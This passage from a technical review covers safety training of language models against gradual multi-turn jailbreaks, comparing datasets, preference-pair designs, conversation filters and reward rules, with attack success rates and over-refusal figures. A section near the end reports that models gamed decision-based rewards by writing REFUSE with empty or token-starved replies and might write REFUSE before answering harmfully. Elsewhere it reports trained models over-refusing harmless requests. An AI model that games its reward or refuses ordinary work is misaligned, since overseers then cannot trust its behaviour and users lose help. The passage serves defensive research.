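Ma and colleagues matched the harmful conversations with an equal number of harmless ones from UltraChat, a large public collection. The two sets were similar in length and surface form, so that neither feature would predict harmfulness. The trained models still became more cautious. With the judge-free version of the reward, over-refusal on XSTest rose from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen3-8B. One likely reason is that UltraChat conversations are mostly about ordinary subjects, so topic still predicted harmfulness.

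When Ma and colleagues increased the share of harmless data of the same kind, over-refusal fell only slightly. Increasing the share of harmful conversations made the model more robust to human attackers, but over-refusal rose steeply and answers got worse.

A better match is a conversation that moves towards a sensitive subject but turns out to be harmless. Miah, Anika and colleagues (August 2026) built 600 of these in *TRACE*, a different method from Li and colleagues' *TRACE* (October 2026). They started from single requests that sound dangerous but that a safe model should answer, and had a language model write up to three earlier turns leading to each one. In the bookshop example, a customer might ask about the characters, then the last chapter, and finally how many pages that chapter has. The researchers combined the 600 conversations with 4,000 harmful and 2,400 ordinary ones.

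After fine-tuning on the harmful and ordinary conversations alone, their model fully answered 85.8% of the prompts in PHTest, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. A second stage of training, which added the sensitive conversations, raised this to 93.0%, close to the original model's 93.2%. The second stage also switched from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, so the new data may account for only part of the improvement. PHTest, like XSTest, is also limited to single prompts.

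The STEER pipeline instead gets close matches by rewriting one request into a harmless version and a version with a disguised risk, then expanding each into a conversation. This makes topic alone a poor guide to which conversation is harmful.

Harmless conversations also need good replies, and the model's own replies may be unsuitable if it already refuses too much. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* describes sampling four replies to each harmless prompt and training on one that isn't a refusal. A model with 8 billion parameters refused 17.5% of the time, and 91% of the prompts yielded at least one usable reply. If refusals had been spread evenly over the prompts, nearly every prompt would have yielded one. The other 9% must therefore be prompts that the model refuses almost every time, where it most needs a helpful example. A developer needs to get replies to these prompts from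 a person or another model.

### Three units of comparison

Once the conversations exist, the developer has to decide what a preference pair should contain.

| Unit | What the two sides share | What decides which is better | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two full conversations | Often only the opening | A rater or judge reads both to the end | The label doesn't show where the worse one failed |
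| Two replies after the same history | Everything before the reply | A rater compares the replies, or a judge scores how each conversation ends | The later effects of a reply stay hidden unless someone continues the conversation |
| A jailbroken reply and its safe rewrite | Everything before the reply | The developer knows from how the pair arose | The replies may also differ in author, length and style |

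A safe rewrite is a kind of shared-history pair that needs no rater. *RED QUEEN* (2024) collected 11,200 conversations that had jailbroken Llama-3.1-70B and used that model's harmful replies as the rejected side. The larger Llama-3.1-405B wrote the preferred replies, prompted with a hint that the user seemed to have harmful intent and a request to explain the refusal. The model being trained doesn't see this hint, so it has to learn to recognise the intent from the history. *MUSE* (2025) makes similar pairs, including some from risky intermediate turns, but has the model rewrite its own replies.

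*RED QUEEN* used a larger model to write the preferred replies because it gives better refusals. But those replies then differ from the rejected ones in vocabulary and tone as well as safety, so training may reward the larger model's style. Having a model rewrite its own replies avoids much of this problem, but the rewrites are limited by how well it can identify a safe answer.

SafeMTData and XGuard-Train are even simpler. For SafeMTData, Ren and colleagues used a judge to find the first harmful reply in a conversation and replaced it with a refusal. Rahman and colleagues also replaced harmful replies with refusals for XGuard-Train. Both teams then used the conversations for ordinary fine-tuning, which needs only the good reply. A developer can turn this data into preference pairs by keeping the original harmful reply as the rejected one, if the release includes it.

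### Whether raters need to see the ending

Shani and colleagues argue that people should compare only complete conversations, because a reply's quality can depend on later turns. Besides the chatbot that asks a question instead of answering, they describe a seller who opens with a very high price, which looks like a mistake at the time but may be part of a strategy that ends in a better sale. More labels for intermediate replies wouldn't correct such misjudgments.

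In experiments with simulated lessons between a teacher and a student, methods that learned from comparisons of whole conversations did better than methods that treated each turn separately. This shows that the training signal is useful, but the experiments didn't test how accurately human raters judge an intermediate turn, because the preferences came from a language model applying written criteria for good teaching.

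The opposing worry is credit assignment, since a single label doesn't show which turns led to it. Suppose the bookshop assistant gives four excellent answers and then reveals the ending, while in another conversation it is curt from the start and reveals nothing. A safety rater prefers the curt conversation. Training on that label makes all the curt replies more likely, including the needlessly unhelpful ones, and makes the four good answers less likely along with the bad one. With enough pairs these effects may average out, but whole conversations yield few pairs. The human raters in Bai and colleagues' 2022 study made about four comparisons per conversation. Comparing two full conversations gives only one label for both, which is about an eighth as many per conversation.

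Ren and colleagues found that fine-tuning on their conversations made the model less helpful, and they suggested using a reward model that scores each step in more detail. Ma and colleagues tried spreading the outcome reward over every turn instead of giving it only to the last reply, as their standard method does. Safety fell, and the model became more willing to comply in general, because most turns in their conversations were harmless and diluted the signal about the harmful request.

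Hindsight is another problem for safety data. A rater who knows that the customer eventually asked for the ending may blame the assistant for saying which characters appear in the last chapter. But at turn 3 the assistant couldn't know that request was coming, and most customers who ask about the characters may have no interest in spoilers. A fair label for the reply would average over the ways the conversation could plausibly continue.

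Guo and colleagues use a compromise that partly answers both objections. They take a turn with a harmful reply, have the model write a safer one, and let the conversation continue separately from each. A reward model then scores the endings for safety and helpfulness, and the best and worst become the preference pair. Because the two replies share a history, the label applies to one identifiable choice, but it also reflects how the conversation went afterward.

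This requires a simulated user, and a single continuation gives only a noisy estimate of which reply is better. Suppose that reply A leads to a safe ending 80% of the time and reply B 50% of the time. With one continuation each, A looks better in 40% of cases, B looks better in 10%, and the rest are ties, so one in five of the untied pairs has the wrong label. More continuations reduce the error but take more compute, as do methods that try to label every turn by its contribution to the outcome.

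For most developers, it is practical to use shared-history pairs when the harmful reply is easy to identify, and to compare full conversations only when the harm builds up gradually. Human labelling of full conversations is also expensive. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* calls manual preference annotation prohibitive for dialogue because the texts are longer and more varied, and training needs more of them.

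### XGuard-Train and SafeMTData compared

The clearest lesson about sources comes from Rahman and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on general instruction data, either alone or mixed with one of the two safety datasets. They then attacked the models with X-Teaming, which had generated XGuard-Train, and ActorAttack, which had generated SafeMTData. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

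| Model and safety data | X-Teaming | ActorAttack | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 80.5 | 44.0 | 62.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SafeMTData | 49.1 | 8.9 | 29.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, XGuard-Train | 22.6 | 18.9 | 20.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, none | 79.2 | 21.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, SafeMTData | 77.4 | 8.8 | 43.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, XGuard-Train | 40.9 | 18.2 | 29.6 |

The Llama figures for the two safety datasets come from the text of Rahman and colleagues' paper. Their results table reports a more extensive version of X-Teaming, with up to 50 plans and ten turns. It succeeded 93.7% of the time against the SafeMTData model and 52.2% against the XGuard-Train model, which raises the mean success rates to 51.3% and 35.6%. The XGuard-Train model does better in both sets of figures, but neither model is close to safe against the more extensive attack.

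Each dataset protected best against the attack that had produced it. On Llama, SafeMTData cut ActorAttack's success rate by 80% but X-Teaming's by only 39%. XGuard-Train protected better against the attack it wasn't built from, cutting ActorAttack's success rate by 57% and X-Teaming's by 72%. On Qwen, neither dataset helped much against the other attack. SafeMTData lowered X-Teaming's success rate by less than two percentage points, and XGuard-Train lowered ActorAttack's by about three.

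Some of XGuard-Train's advantage could come from its size rather than its variety, because the training used 14,000 of its conversations, more than eight times as many as SafeMTData contains. The average also includes the attack used to build each dataset. A test with only attacks new to both datasets would be a fairer comparison.

Miah and colleagues ran something closer to that test. They attacked an XGuard-Train model in seven ways, and its ASR ranged from 19.2% for ActorAttack to 79.2% for Chain-of-Attacks. The mean was 44.4%, compared with 74.9% for a model with no added defence. They trained their own model on conversations from five attacks, and two others left out of its training succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time. This suggests that mixing sources helps, though their model also writes an analysis of the conversation before each reply, which probably accounts for part of the improvement.

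Even five automated sources may not cover the attacks people use. Ma and colleagues also mixed five kinds of attack, and their Llama model with the judge-free reward had a safe rate above 96% on four test sets, but only 58.5% on the human conversations in MHJ. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore probably add another source before generating more conversations from the first, and should report results for each attack separately, since a mean like 29.0% can hide a result of 49.1% on one attack.

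### Filtering whole conversations in the STEER pipeline

Generated conversations vary in quality, and one unsafe reply in the middle can teach the wrong lesson. *SaFeR-Steer* describes a filter for this. The pipeline begins with single requests about images, which a generator expands into about 105,000 candidate conversations of roughly eight turns. For the fine-tuning set, one model then rewrites the user's messages to fit the conversation so far and another writes careful replies. A judge scores the reply in each turn $t$ for safety, $S_t$, and helpfulness, $H_t$. A conversation of $T$ turns stays in the set only if

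$$\min(S_1,\dots,S_T)\ge m_S\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{H_1+\dots+H_T}{T}\ge m_H,$$

where $m_S$ and $m_H$ are thresholds. After the filter, deduplication and sampling, 12,934 conversations remain for fine-tuning. A separate set of 2,000 for reinforcement learning concentrates on risks that depend on the history.

Suppose scores run from −3 to 3 and both thresholds are 2. If the bookshop assistant's five replies score 3, 3, 3, −1 and 3 for safety, the average is 2.2, but the filter discards the conversation because the fourth reply scores below 2. If all five replies are perfectly safe but the last is a refusal, they might score 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1 for helpfulness. The filter keeps this conversation because it uses the average for helpfulness, which is again 2.2. A minimum on helpfulness would have removed it, along with most other conversations that end in a proper refusal.

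*SaFeR-Steer* states that the filter removes conversations with unsafe or unhelpful content at any point, but the formula guarantees this only for safety because it averages helpfulness across turns. An unnecessary refusal at turn 2 can pass the filter if the other replies are helpful enough. A developer worried about over-refusal could set a minimum helpfulness score for each turn with a harmless request.

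Small failure rates add up over many turns here too, so the filter removes a larger share of the longer conversations. If each reply has an independent 95% chance of passing, about 90% of two-turn conversations pass but only about 60% of ten-turn ones. Consistent with this, the STEER fine-tuning set averages 6.23 turns, down from about eight among the candidates, although the later sampling may also have lowered the average.

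The effect can undo length matching. Suppose each reply passes the filter 90% of the time in harmful conversations and 99% in harmless ones, and the set starts with equal numbers of both at every length. After filtering, harmful conversations make up 45% of those with two turns but only 28% of those with ten. The model could then learn that long conversations are usually safe, the opposite of what it needs to learn to handle gradual escalation. Developers should therefore match lengths again after the last filter.

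*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* handles judge errors more strictly, by having several judges assess every conversation and discarding any on which they disagree. Human annotators checked 10% of the remaining data and agreed with the labels only 86% of the time. Requiring unanimity also removes borderline conversations, from which a model may have the most to learn, so it would be sensible to add a small human-labelled set of them.

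### Checks before training

Counting the refusals among the preferred replies before any training run is worthwhile, because a low share may mean that the pairs will teach the model little about refusing. Ma and colleagues found this when they applied the method from *MUSE* to Qwen3-8B. With a data mixture in which 32% of the preferred replies were refusals, the trained model behaved like the untrained one. They switched to a part of the data with 89% refusals, and the mean safe rate rose from 46.1% before training to 85.7%. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 7.2% to 20.4%. The 89% isn't a general target, since the two parts of the data contained different conversations and the original setup had worked on Llama. Separate counts for harmful and harmless conversations are best, because almost any preferred refusal in a harmless conversation is an error.

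Reply length within pairs needs the same attention. If every preferred reply is a two-sentence refusal and every rejected one is a long answer, the model can reduce the loss just by writing shorter replies. Pairs built on harmless requests, in which the longer, fuller answer is preferred, help prevent this.

A simple way to look for other shortcuts is to train a small classifier to separate harmful from harmless conversations using only the number of turns, message length and topic. If the classifier does much better than chance, the model in training can probably use the same cues.

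Leakage between training and test data can make the final results look better than they are. XGuard-Train has about three conversations for each harmful goal. If a developer set aside a random 10% of the conversations for testing, 99% of those would share a goal with at least one training conversation. Developers therefore have to split the data by goal, keeping all conversations with the same goal together, and should use a similarity search to catch goals that differ only in wording. Miah and colleagues split their 300 goals this way, using 180 for training and validation and 120 for the final test. Ren and colleagues started from requests that other researchers had already filtered to remove overlap with HarmBench, the benchmark they used for testing.

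A test that pairs new goals with familiar attacks doesn't show how a model handles new attacks, so Ma and colleagues also tested on three datasets not used in training, including MHJ. But two of their five training attacks imitate tactics that Li, Han and colleagues had catalogued while collecting MHJ. The model's 58.5% safe rate on that dataset may therefore overestimate how well it would do against people using methods it has never seen.

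## Scoring a whole conversation

Once the conversations are ready, a developer has to decide what makes one better than another. Reinforcement learning requires a score for each conversation, and the scoring rule determines which mistakes lower that score only slightly.

Suppose a judge scores each of the bookshop assistant's replies from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). In the first conversation, the assistant gives four excellent replies and then reveals the novel's ending in turn 5, so its scores are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. In the second, it reveals the ending in turn 3 and answers well otherwise. In the third, it is cautious and a little unhelpful throughout, and every reply scores 0.7.

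| Rule | Ending revealed in turn 5 | Ending revealed in turn 3 | Five replies at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Half minimum, half average | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Final reply only | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Hard penalty for any score below 0.5 | Penalty | Penalty | No penalty |

The average ranks both conversations that gave the ending away above the cautious one, because four good replies outweigh one bad one. The minimum ranks the cautious conversation higher, but it depends only on the worst reply, so four perfect replies and one 0.7 score the same as five 0.7s. Scoring only the final reply misses the mistake in turn 3. A hard penalty catches both mistakes but needs a second score to rank the conversations without violations.

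### Weighting the worst turn

*SaFeR-Steer* combines the minimum and the average. During training, a language model scores every reply for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, and the method merges the three into one turn score $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The reward for a conversation of $T$ turns is

$$R=\lambda\,\min(r_1,\dots,r_T)+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{r_1+\dots+r_T}{T},\qquad 0\le\lambda\le 1.$$

In the bookshop example, a conversation that reveals the ending scores $0.74-0.64\lambda$, which is below 0.70 when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.0625. A small weight on the minimum is therefore enough to reverse the ranking when one reply is very bad. At $\lambda=0.5$, raising the worst of five scores by 0.1 adds 0.06 to the reward, while raising any other score by the same amount adds only 0.01. The average still matters because it rewards the model for recovering after a mistake. The paper's table of reinforcement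 learning settings omits $\lambda$, so a developer has to tune it.

The minimum applies to the merged score, so the worst turn may be unhelpful rather than unsafe. This discourages needless refusals, but with some weightings a needless refusal could lower the conversation's score as much as a harmful reply that the user found useful. A developer who wants to prioritize safety could take the minimum of the safety scores alone and average the helpfulness scores, as the STEER data filter does.

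*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* keeps the average but changes its weights. For each turn, it takes the variance of the safety scores across rollouts, $\mathrm{Var}_t$, and their mean, $\bar s_t$, and computes

$$U_t=\mathrm{Var}_t\,e^{-\bar s_t},\qquad \text{weight of turn } t=\frac{e^{U_t}}{e^{U_1}+\dots+e^{U_T}}.$$

If every rollout gets the same low score on a turn, the variance is zero, so $U_t$ is zero and the turn gets the smallest possible weight, the same as a turn that is always safe. The factor $e^{-\bar s_t}$ can't correct this, although according to the paper it also deals with turns on which the model is consistently unsafe. Under GRPO this does little extra harm, because GRPO has nothing to compare when the scores are identical. How much the weights differ also depends on the scoring scale. With scores from 0 to 1, no turn can get more than about 17% more weight than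 another, so the rule is close to a plain average.

### *SaFeR-Steer*'s results

*SaFeR-Steer* used this reward in the GRPO stage of training models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The table gives percentages of test conversations. The pass mark for safety is again an average of 2.8, and for helpfulness it is 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | Passes on safety | Passes on helpfulness | Any unsafe reply | Final reply fails |
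|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, before training | 12.55 | 27.13 | 82.06 | 55.65 |
| 3B, fine-tuned | 41.61 | 57.57 | – | – |
| 3B, full method | 55.58 | 70.27 | 32.18 | 2.55 |
| 7B, before training | 24.66 | 46.48 | 67.85 | 44.31 |
| 7B, fine-tuned | 50.31 | 66.86 | – | – |
| 7B, full method | 64.89 | 72.35 | 28.21 | 3.37 |

Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's safety by about 14 points at both sizes. It also raised helpfulness, so the model did not become safer just by refusing more. But the full method's advantage over training on single requests was smaller for the larger model. The best single-turn method scored 32.38% at 3B and 55.19% at 7B, where it beat fine-tuning on conversations and came within ten points of the full method.

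A conversation can fail on safety without containing anything harmful. The judge is instructed to give a firm, neutral refusal a 3, a refusal with a lecture a 2 and a bare refusal a 0. Test conversations have at most ten turns, so a conversation can lose at most two points in total and still reach the 2.8 average needed to pass. One bare refusal loses three points and fails the conversation, as does any reply rated harmful, so the average behaves much like a minimum. The safety column therefore measures the manner of refusing as well as harm, and the share of conversations with any unsafe reply is the better guide to danger.

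The last two columns show that nearly a third of the trained 3B model's conversations contained an unsafe reply, but only 2.55% failed at the end. If both columns use a similar standard for failure, a judge that set the reward from the final reply alone would miss more than 90% of the conversations that contained an unsafe reply.

*SaFeR-Steer* also estimates the share of conversations that have had no failure by each turn, using a method from medical statistics that allows for conversations of different lengths. Training raised that share at turn 8 from 6% to 68% for the 3B model and from 13% to 71% for the 7B model. These failures include bare refusals, but the result was similar when only replies rated harmful were counted: the share without a failure after ten turns rose from 9% to 80%. The paper reports that training moves failures to later turns, but most of the improvement comes from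 conversations that no longer fail within the test.

SafeMT, a separate benchmark, gives better evidence about the later turns because *SaFeR-Steer* reports the 3B model's attack success rate on it by conversation length.

| Turns in the conversation | ASR before training (%) | ASR after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.55 | 6.15 |
| 4 | 41.85 | 16.65 |
| 6 | 38.40 | 17.65 |
| 8 | 33.50 | 20.75 |

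Training cut the attack success rate by 76% in two-turn conversations but by only 38% in eight-turn ones. The model therefore remains most vulnerable in long conversations, where attackers have more turns to escalate gradually.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the reward. Removing it lowered the 3B model's safety result from 55.58% to 51.09% and its helpfulness result from 70.27% to 65.91%. Safety fell on all five test sets, by about three to seven points, which suggests that the effect is real. But the paper doesn't state which reward replaced it. If the replacement was a plain average, the drop measures the benefit of using the minimum, but not if it was a score for the final reply. Removing the fine-tuning stage led to a 31-point drop, so the scoring rule seems to matter much less than starting from a fine-tuned model.

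### Whether averaging is "insufficient by construction"

*Cognitive Firewall* (Guida, Shikhhamzayev and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger claim against averages. It describes a separate model placed between the user and a chatbot to block dangerous exchanges, and reports that one analysis shows averaging the risk of each turn to be "insufficient by construction". If that were true in general, it would also rule out the average as a training reward.

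They cite *Peak + Accumulation* (Corll, 2026), which analyzes filters that search messages for suspicious phrases without using a language model. Each turn gets a risk score, where higher is worse, and the filter blocks a conversation if its combined score reaches 0.7. Corll's theorem is that if every turn has the same score $s$, any weighted average of the scores is also $s$, however many turns there are. Twenty turns that each score 0.5 therefore average 0.5, so a filter that averages the scores never blocks the conversation.

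The theorem is correct, but it applies to maximums as well as averages. For example, the maximum of twenty scores of 0.5 is also 0.5. Corll's objection therefore also applies to judging a conversation by its riskiest turn, which means taking the maximum risk score or the minimum safety score. The rule used by Guida and colleagues, which blocks as soon as any one of four checks detects danger, is also a kind of maximum.

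Corll also writes that such a persistent attack scores the same as one suspicious turn in an otherwise clean conversation. This is wrong for an average, because one score of 0.5 among nineteen zeros averages only 0.025 with equal weights. Averaging therefore has a separate weakness, dilution, in which harmless turns hide a bad one. Taking the minimum fixes dilution but not accumulation, in which many slightly risky turns should together count as dangerous.

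A rule that accumulates risk across turns must be able to rate a conversation as riskier than its worst turn. Corll's formula starts from the highest turn risk and adds 0.45 times the share of suspicious turns. It adds more for variety and escalation. Four suspicious turns at 0.5 then score $0.5+0.45=0.95$, and the filter blocks them. If the turn scores are probabilities that each reply is safe, and the risks are independent, the natural rule is to multiply them. The cautious conversation, with five replies at 0.7, then has only a 17% chance of being safe throughout, which is still higher than the 7% for the conversation with four 0.9s and a 0.1.

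No rule for combining turn scores can detect a danger that those scores don't reflect. Corll's filter caught 90.8% of 588 test attacks and wrongly flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations, but nearly all of those attacks were assembled from known suspicious phrases. It caught none of the gradual-escalation conversations in SafeMTData, with either the average or the new formula, because their wording is innocuous and the filter had nothing to add up.

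A judge that reads the conversation history helps. One of the four checks in the system built by Guida and colleagues reads the full transcript for signs of escalation, and it accounted for 48 of the 50 Crescendo conversations that the system blocked. On human-written attacks, the system had an attack success rate of 14%, compared with 40% and 50% for two rival systems that reduce a conversation to a score. But Guida and colleagues built both rivals themselves from published descriptions, and one rescores the whole conversation at every turn instead of averaging. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of averaging.

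The ceiling matters less for training than for a filter, because GRPO has no fixed threshold and only compares conversations that start from the same point. If those conversations have the same number of turns, the average ranks them exactly as the total would. Dilution is still a good reason not to use the average alone, because it can cause a harmful conversation to rank above a safe one.

### A hard penalty for any violation

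Even with a combined reward, good replies can partly make up for a bad one. At $\lambda=0.5$, the bookshop assistant's conversation with one reply at 0.1 still scores 0.42, more than a conversation with five replies at 0.4. Some developers want a violation to outweigh anything the model does well.

Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, do this for a model that practises dementia care with a simulated patient. Their method, T²-GRPO, asks a judge once per conversation whether the caregiver did anything seriously unsafe, such as endorsing a dangerous action. It applies the penalty to the advantage instead of the reward:

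$$A_t=\begin{cases}A_t^{\text{perf}} & \text{if the conversation has no violation}\\[2pt] -\kappa & \text{if it has one.}\end{cases}$$

Here $A_t^{\text{perf}}$ measures the quality of care, and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. Every turn of a violating conversation gets the same negative advantage, including the good turns before the violation.

With the penalty placed here, the model can learn even from a group in which every conversation contains a violation. Under an ordinary GRPO reward, it would learn nothing if they all scored the same, but with the hard penalty they all get $-\kappa$ and become less likely. The model still gets no signal about what to do instead. The penalty also gives no credit for recovery, since an assistant that stops after one violation gets the same penalty as one that continues.

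Song and colleagues say that a violating conversation always gets a more negative advantage than any clean one in its group, but this is guaranteed only if $\kappa$ is above 5. The quality advantage is the sum of five rankings, three for the whole conversation and two for the turn, each running from −1 to 1. A clean conversation that ranks last on all five gets −5. With $\kappa=1$, training would then discourage clumsy but safe care five times as strongly as a violation.

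In their tests, adding only the penalty to an existing method lowered the share of conversations with a violation from 7.6% to 2.8%, but the quality-of-care score fell slightly, from 0.74 to 0.72. Adding it to the version with their other improvements lowered violations from 6.8% to 2.1%, while quality stayed at 0.82. With 200 test scenarios, the second drop is about ten conversations. The penalty thus seems to reduce violations without much loss of quality, at least when other parts of the reward support good care. But the simulated patients were not trying to extract harmful content, so the experiment doesn't show how well the penalty works against users who gradually escalate their requests.

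### Comparing complete conversations

A developer can also avoid turn scores by training a reward model on pairs of better and worse conversations, as in *MUSIC*. The model learns to give a whole conversation one score. It can in principle detect accumulation, because that score can fall outside the range of scores the individual turns would get. But it can also learn shortcuts from its training pairs, such as scoring by length or tone.

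In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026) use a language model judge to compare conversations during training, without a separate reward model. They train agents that carry out tasks with software tools, so the conversations contain actions as well as text. The agent makes four complete attempts at each task, and the judge compares every pair and picks the safer and more appropriate attempt. An attempt's reward is its number of wins, plus half a point for each tie. If A beats the other three, B beats C and D, and C ties with D, the rewards are 3, 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

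The main advantage of comparisons is that they can rank attempts that would all get the same simple label. Without a ranking, the model would learn nothing from those attempts. Identical labels are common when a model is fairly good. If 90% of its attempts are acceptable, about 66% of groups of four will have identical labels. Ma and colleagues, whose reward is also a simple 0 or 1, deal with this by sampling 16 rollouts per prompt, which would reduce that share to about 19%. Comparisons avoid the problem with fewer rollouts, although comparing every pair among four attempts takes six judgments.

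The evidence for comparisons is modest. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced them with separate labels, their agent refused 79% of harmful tasks instead of 87%, and attacks hidden in the output of its tools succeeded 44% of the time instead of 33%. But six repeated runs of the main method gave refusal rates from 75% to 94%, so the first difference could easily be chance. The second difference was larger than the variation between repeated runs would suggest, but it comes from a single run with separate labels.

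Comparisons also have no fixed standard of safety. If all four attempts are unsafe, the least bad one still gets a positive advantage, so training makes it more likely. The hard penalty would discourage all four. A developer could use both methods, with comparisons to rank the safe conversations and a penalty for the unsafe ones.

### Checking a written decision

Every rule so far relies on a judge to read the conversation, and judges often disagree about individual cases. Ma and colleagues found a way to train without a judge. Their model writes two short lines before each reply. The first gives the user's real intent and whether helping could cause harm, and the second gives a decision, COMPLY or REFUSE.

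A program can read the model's decision, REFUSE or COMPLY, without interpreting the reply. The correct final decision is REFUSE if the training conversation comes from a harmful source and COMPLY if it comes from a harmless one. The reward is 1 if the model writes the correct decision at the end of the conversation and a reply follows, and 0 otherwise.

The other version of the reward uses a judge, which accepts either a refusal or a safe alternative in a harmful conversation, and only a helpful answer in a harmless one. The model therefore has a third option, SAFE-REDIRECT. The rule-based version can't include this option because its program needs a single right answer, and both REFUSE and SAFE-REDIRECT would be correct in a harmful conversation. Training with the judge was safer for Llama-3.1-8B, while training with the rule was safer for Qwen3-8B.

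The rule takes little compute and leaves no judge for the model to exploit, but it works only if the label for the whole conversation is also right for the last turn. Suppose someone wrote a script to extract the novel's ending, but the last message only asks when the shop closes. The rule still requires a refusal. Mislabelled last turns like this would teach the model to over-refuse, so a developer should check that the last request in each harmful conversation needs refusing.

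The method also assumes that the decision controls the reply. Ma and colleagues tested this on 104 harmful final requests by replacing the model's two opening lines with their own and letting it write only the reply. Forcing REFUSE made even the untrained models safe every time, while forcing COMPLY sharply reduced their safety. The decision therefore affects the reply.

The trained models, by contrast, stayed much safer than the untrained models even with COMPLY forced on them, and Llama trained with the rule-based reward was about as safe as when the decision wasn't forced. Training had changed the replies as well as the decisions, although the rule didn't take the replies into account. This is reassuring for harmful requests, but it also means that a trained model can refuse after writing COMPLY. The probe used only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether COMPLY reliably leads to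 a helpful answer to a harmless request.

A second probe tested how far the protection extends into the reply. The researchers forced REFUSE, then inserted the first few tokens of a harmful answer for the model to continue. The untrained models lost most of their safety after a handful of tokens. Trained Llama's safety declined gradually, but trained Qwen3 did little better than its untrained version once the inserted text was longer. An attacker who can write into the model's reply, which ordinary chat users can't do, would get past much of this defence.

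Ma and colleagues also tested whether random sampling could get around the decision, since a model that usually refuses might occasionally write COMPLY. They drew 1,248 replies from each model to direct harmful requests, under varied settings. The trained models almost never switched from refusing to writing COMPLY. Untrained Llama rarely switched either, but about two-thirds of its switches led to a harmful reply. The test used only single requests, so a long conversation might still shift the decision.

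Removing parts of the format gave results consistent with the first probe. Without the decision line, a model trained with the judge's reward became less safe on every test set, and it did worse than the original model against human-written attacks. Removing the line about the user's intent reduced safety much less but increased over-refusal. The decision line seems to provide most of the protection, while the intent line helps the model make the right decision.

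### How models gamed the rewards

If the reward depends only on the decision, a model can earn it regardless of what the rest of its output contains. In a harmful conversation, the easiest way is to write REFUSE and then nothing. A model can also leave the reply empty by writing such a long assessment that it runs out of tokens. Ma and colleagues therefore give no reward when the reply is empty.

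This safeguard is minimal, because a single word counts as a reply and the model can still write REFUSE and then answer the harmful request. Ma and colleagues decided not to check the content of replies, partly because the judges in their final tests read only the replies and would have revealed such a mismatch. Those tests protect the published results, but a developer would learn of the problem only after paying for the training run. A judge could reveal it sooner by reading a small sample of the rewarded replies during training.

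The second trick exploited the length of the conversation. At first, Ma and colleagues limited only the total number of tokens in a conversation. The model learned to use up the limit with very long replies to the early, easy turns, so its replies to the later, harder requests were cut off or missing. A judge can mistake this for safe behaviour, because text that the model never writes can't contain anything harmful.

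They blocked this by capping each reply at 2,048 tokens. But in their setup, a conversation could have up to seven turns and 12,288 tokens in total. Six replies at the cap would use all of those tokens, so a seven-turn conversation could still run out before its last and most important reply. To rule this out, a developer needs a total budget that covers a full-length reply in every turn, plus the user's messages.

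Agarwal and colleagues discourage long outputs with a gradual penalty instead. It starts at 400 tokens per turn and reaches one point at 800, enough to cancel one win in the judge's comparisons. This lowers the score for padding without cutting off a reply that needs the space, but training may still favor a long output if it wins enough comparisons to outweigh the penalty.

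## Reinforcement learning from conversation outcomes

A score for a whole conversation arrives after the last reply, but the reply that most needs to change may have come several turns earlier. Reinforcement learning links the score to that earlier reply by estimating how well conversations tend to end after one reply compared with another.

### The value of an earlier reply

Suppose a customer at turn 3 asks the bookshop assistant which characters appear in the last chapter. Reply A names them. Reply B explains that the list would hint at the ending and offers the characters from the first half instead. A judge who saw only these two replies would probably prefer A, because it answers the question.

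To compare their consequences, a developer can let the conversation continue many times from each reply and score the results. Suppose 60% of the conversations after A end well and score 0.9, while the other 40% give the ending away and score 0.1. After B, 90% end well but score only 0.8, because the assistant was less helpful, and 10% score 0.1. The averages are 0.58 for A and 0.73 for B. They estimate the two replies' Q-values:

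$$Q^{\pi}(h_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(C)\;\big|\;h_t,\,a_t,\ \text{later replies from }\pi\big],$$

where $R(C)$ is the score of the completed conversation $C$. Making B more likely at turn 3 therefore raises the expected final score, even though no judge ever scored turn 3 by itself.

A reply's Q-value changes when the model's later behaviour changes. Suppose training teaches the assistant to refuse reliably at turn 5, so that only 5% of conversations after A give the ending away. A's value rises to $0.95\times0.9+0.05\times0.1=0.86$, which is more than B could reach even if every conversation after it ended well, so naming the characters is now the better reply. Caution in early turns is worthwhile only while the model handles later turns badly, and a developer who relies on old estimates may train the model to refuse early requests unnecessarily.

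The value also depends on who plays the user. If every simulated customer is trying to get the ending, A looks worse than it is for ordinary customers. Reinforcement learning therefore needs harmless conversations as much as fine-tuning does.

### MTPO and self-play

In 2024, Shani and colleagues introduced Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which learns from comparisons between completed conversations. They studied dialogue quality, not safety, and used models that are very old and small by today's standards. Their method still helps explain what a Q-value can mean when there are no scores.

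RLHF turns comparisons into scores with the Bradley-Terry formula, but scores can't represent every pattern of preference. If judges usually prefer conversation X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, no three numbers fit. MTPO therefore uses the probability that one conversation beats another. A policy then has no value by itself, only a rate of winning against some other policy, so MTPO's Q-value involves two policies:

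$$Q^{\pi,\bar\pi}(h_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(C\succ\bar C)\;\big|\;h_t,a_t\big].$$

Here $C$ is the conversation that policy $\pi$ continues from the given history and reply, and $\bar C$ is a separate conversation that the comparison policy $\bar\pi$ conducts from the first turn. The full definition also subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference policy in the remaining turns.

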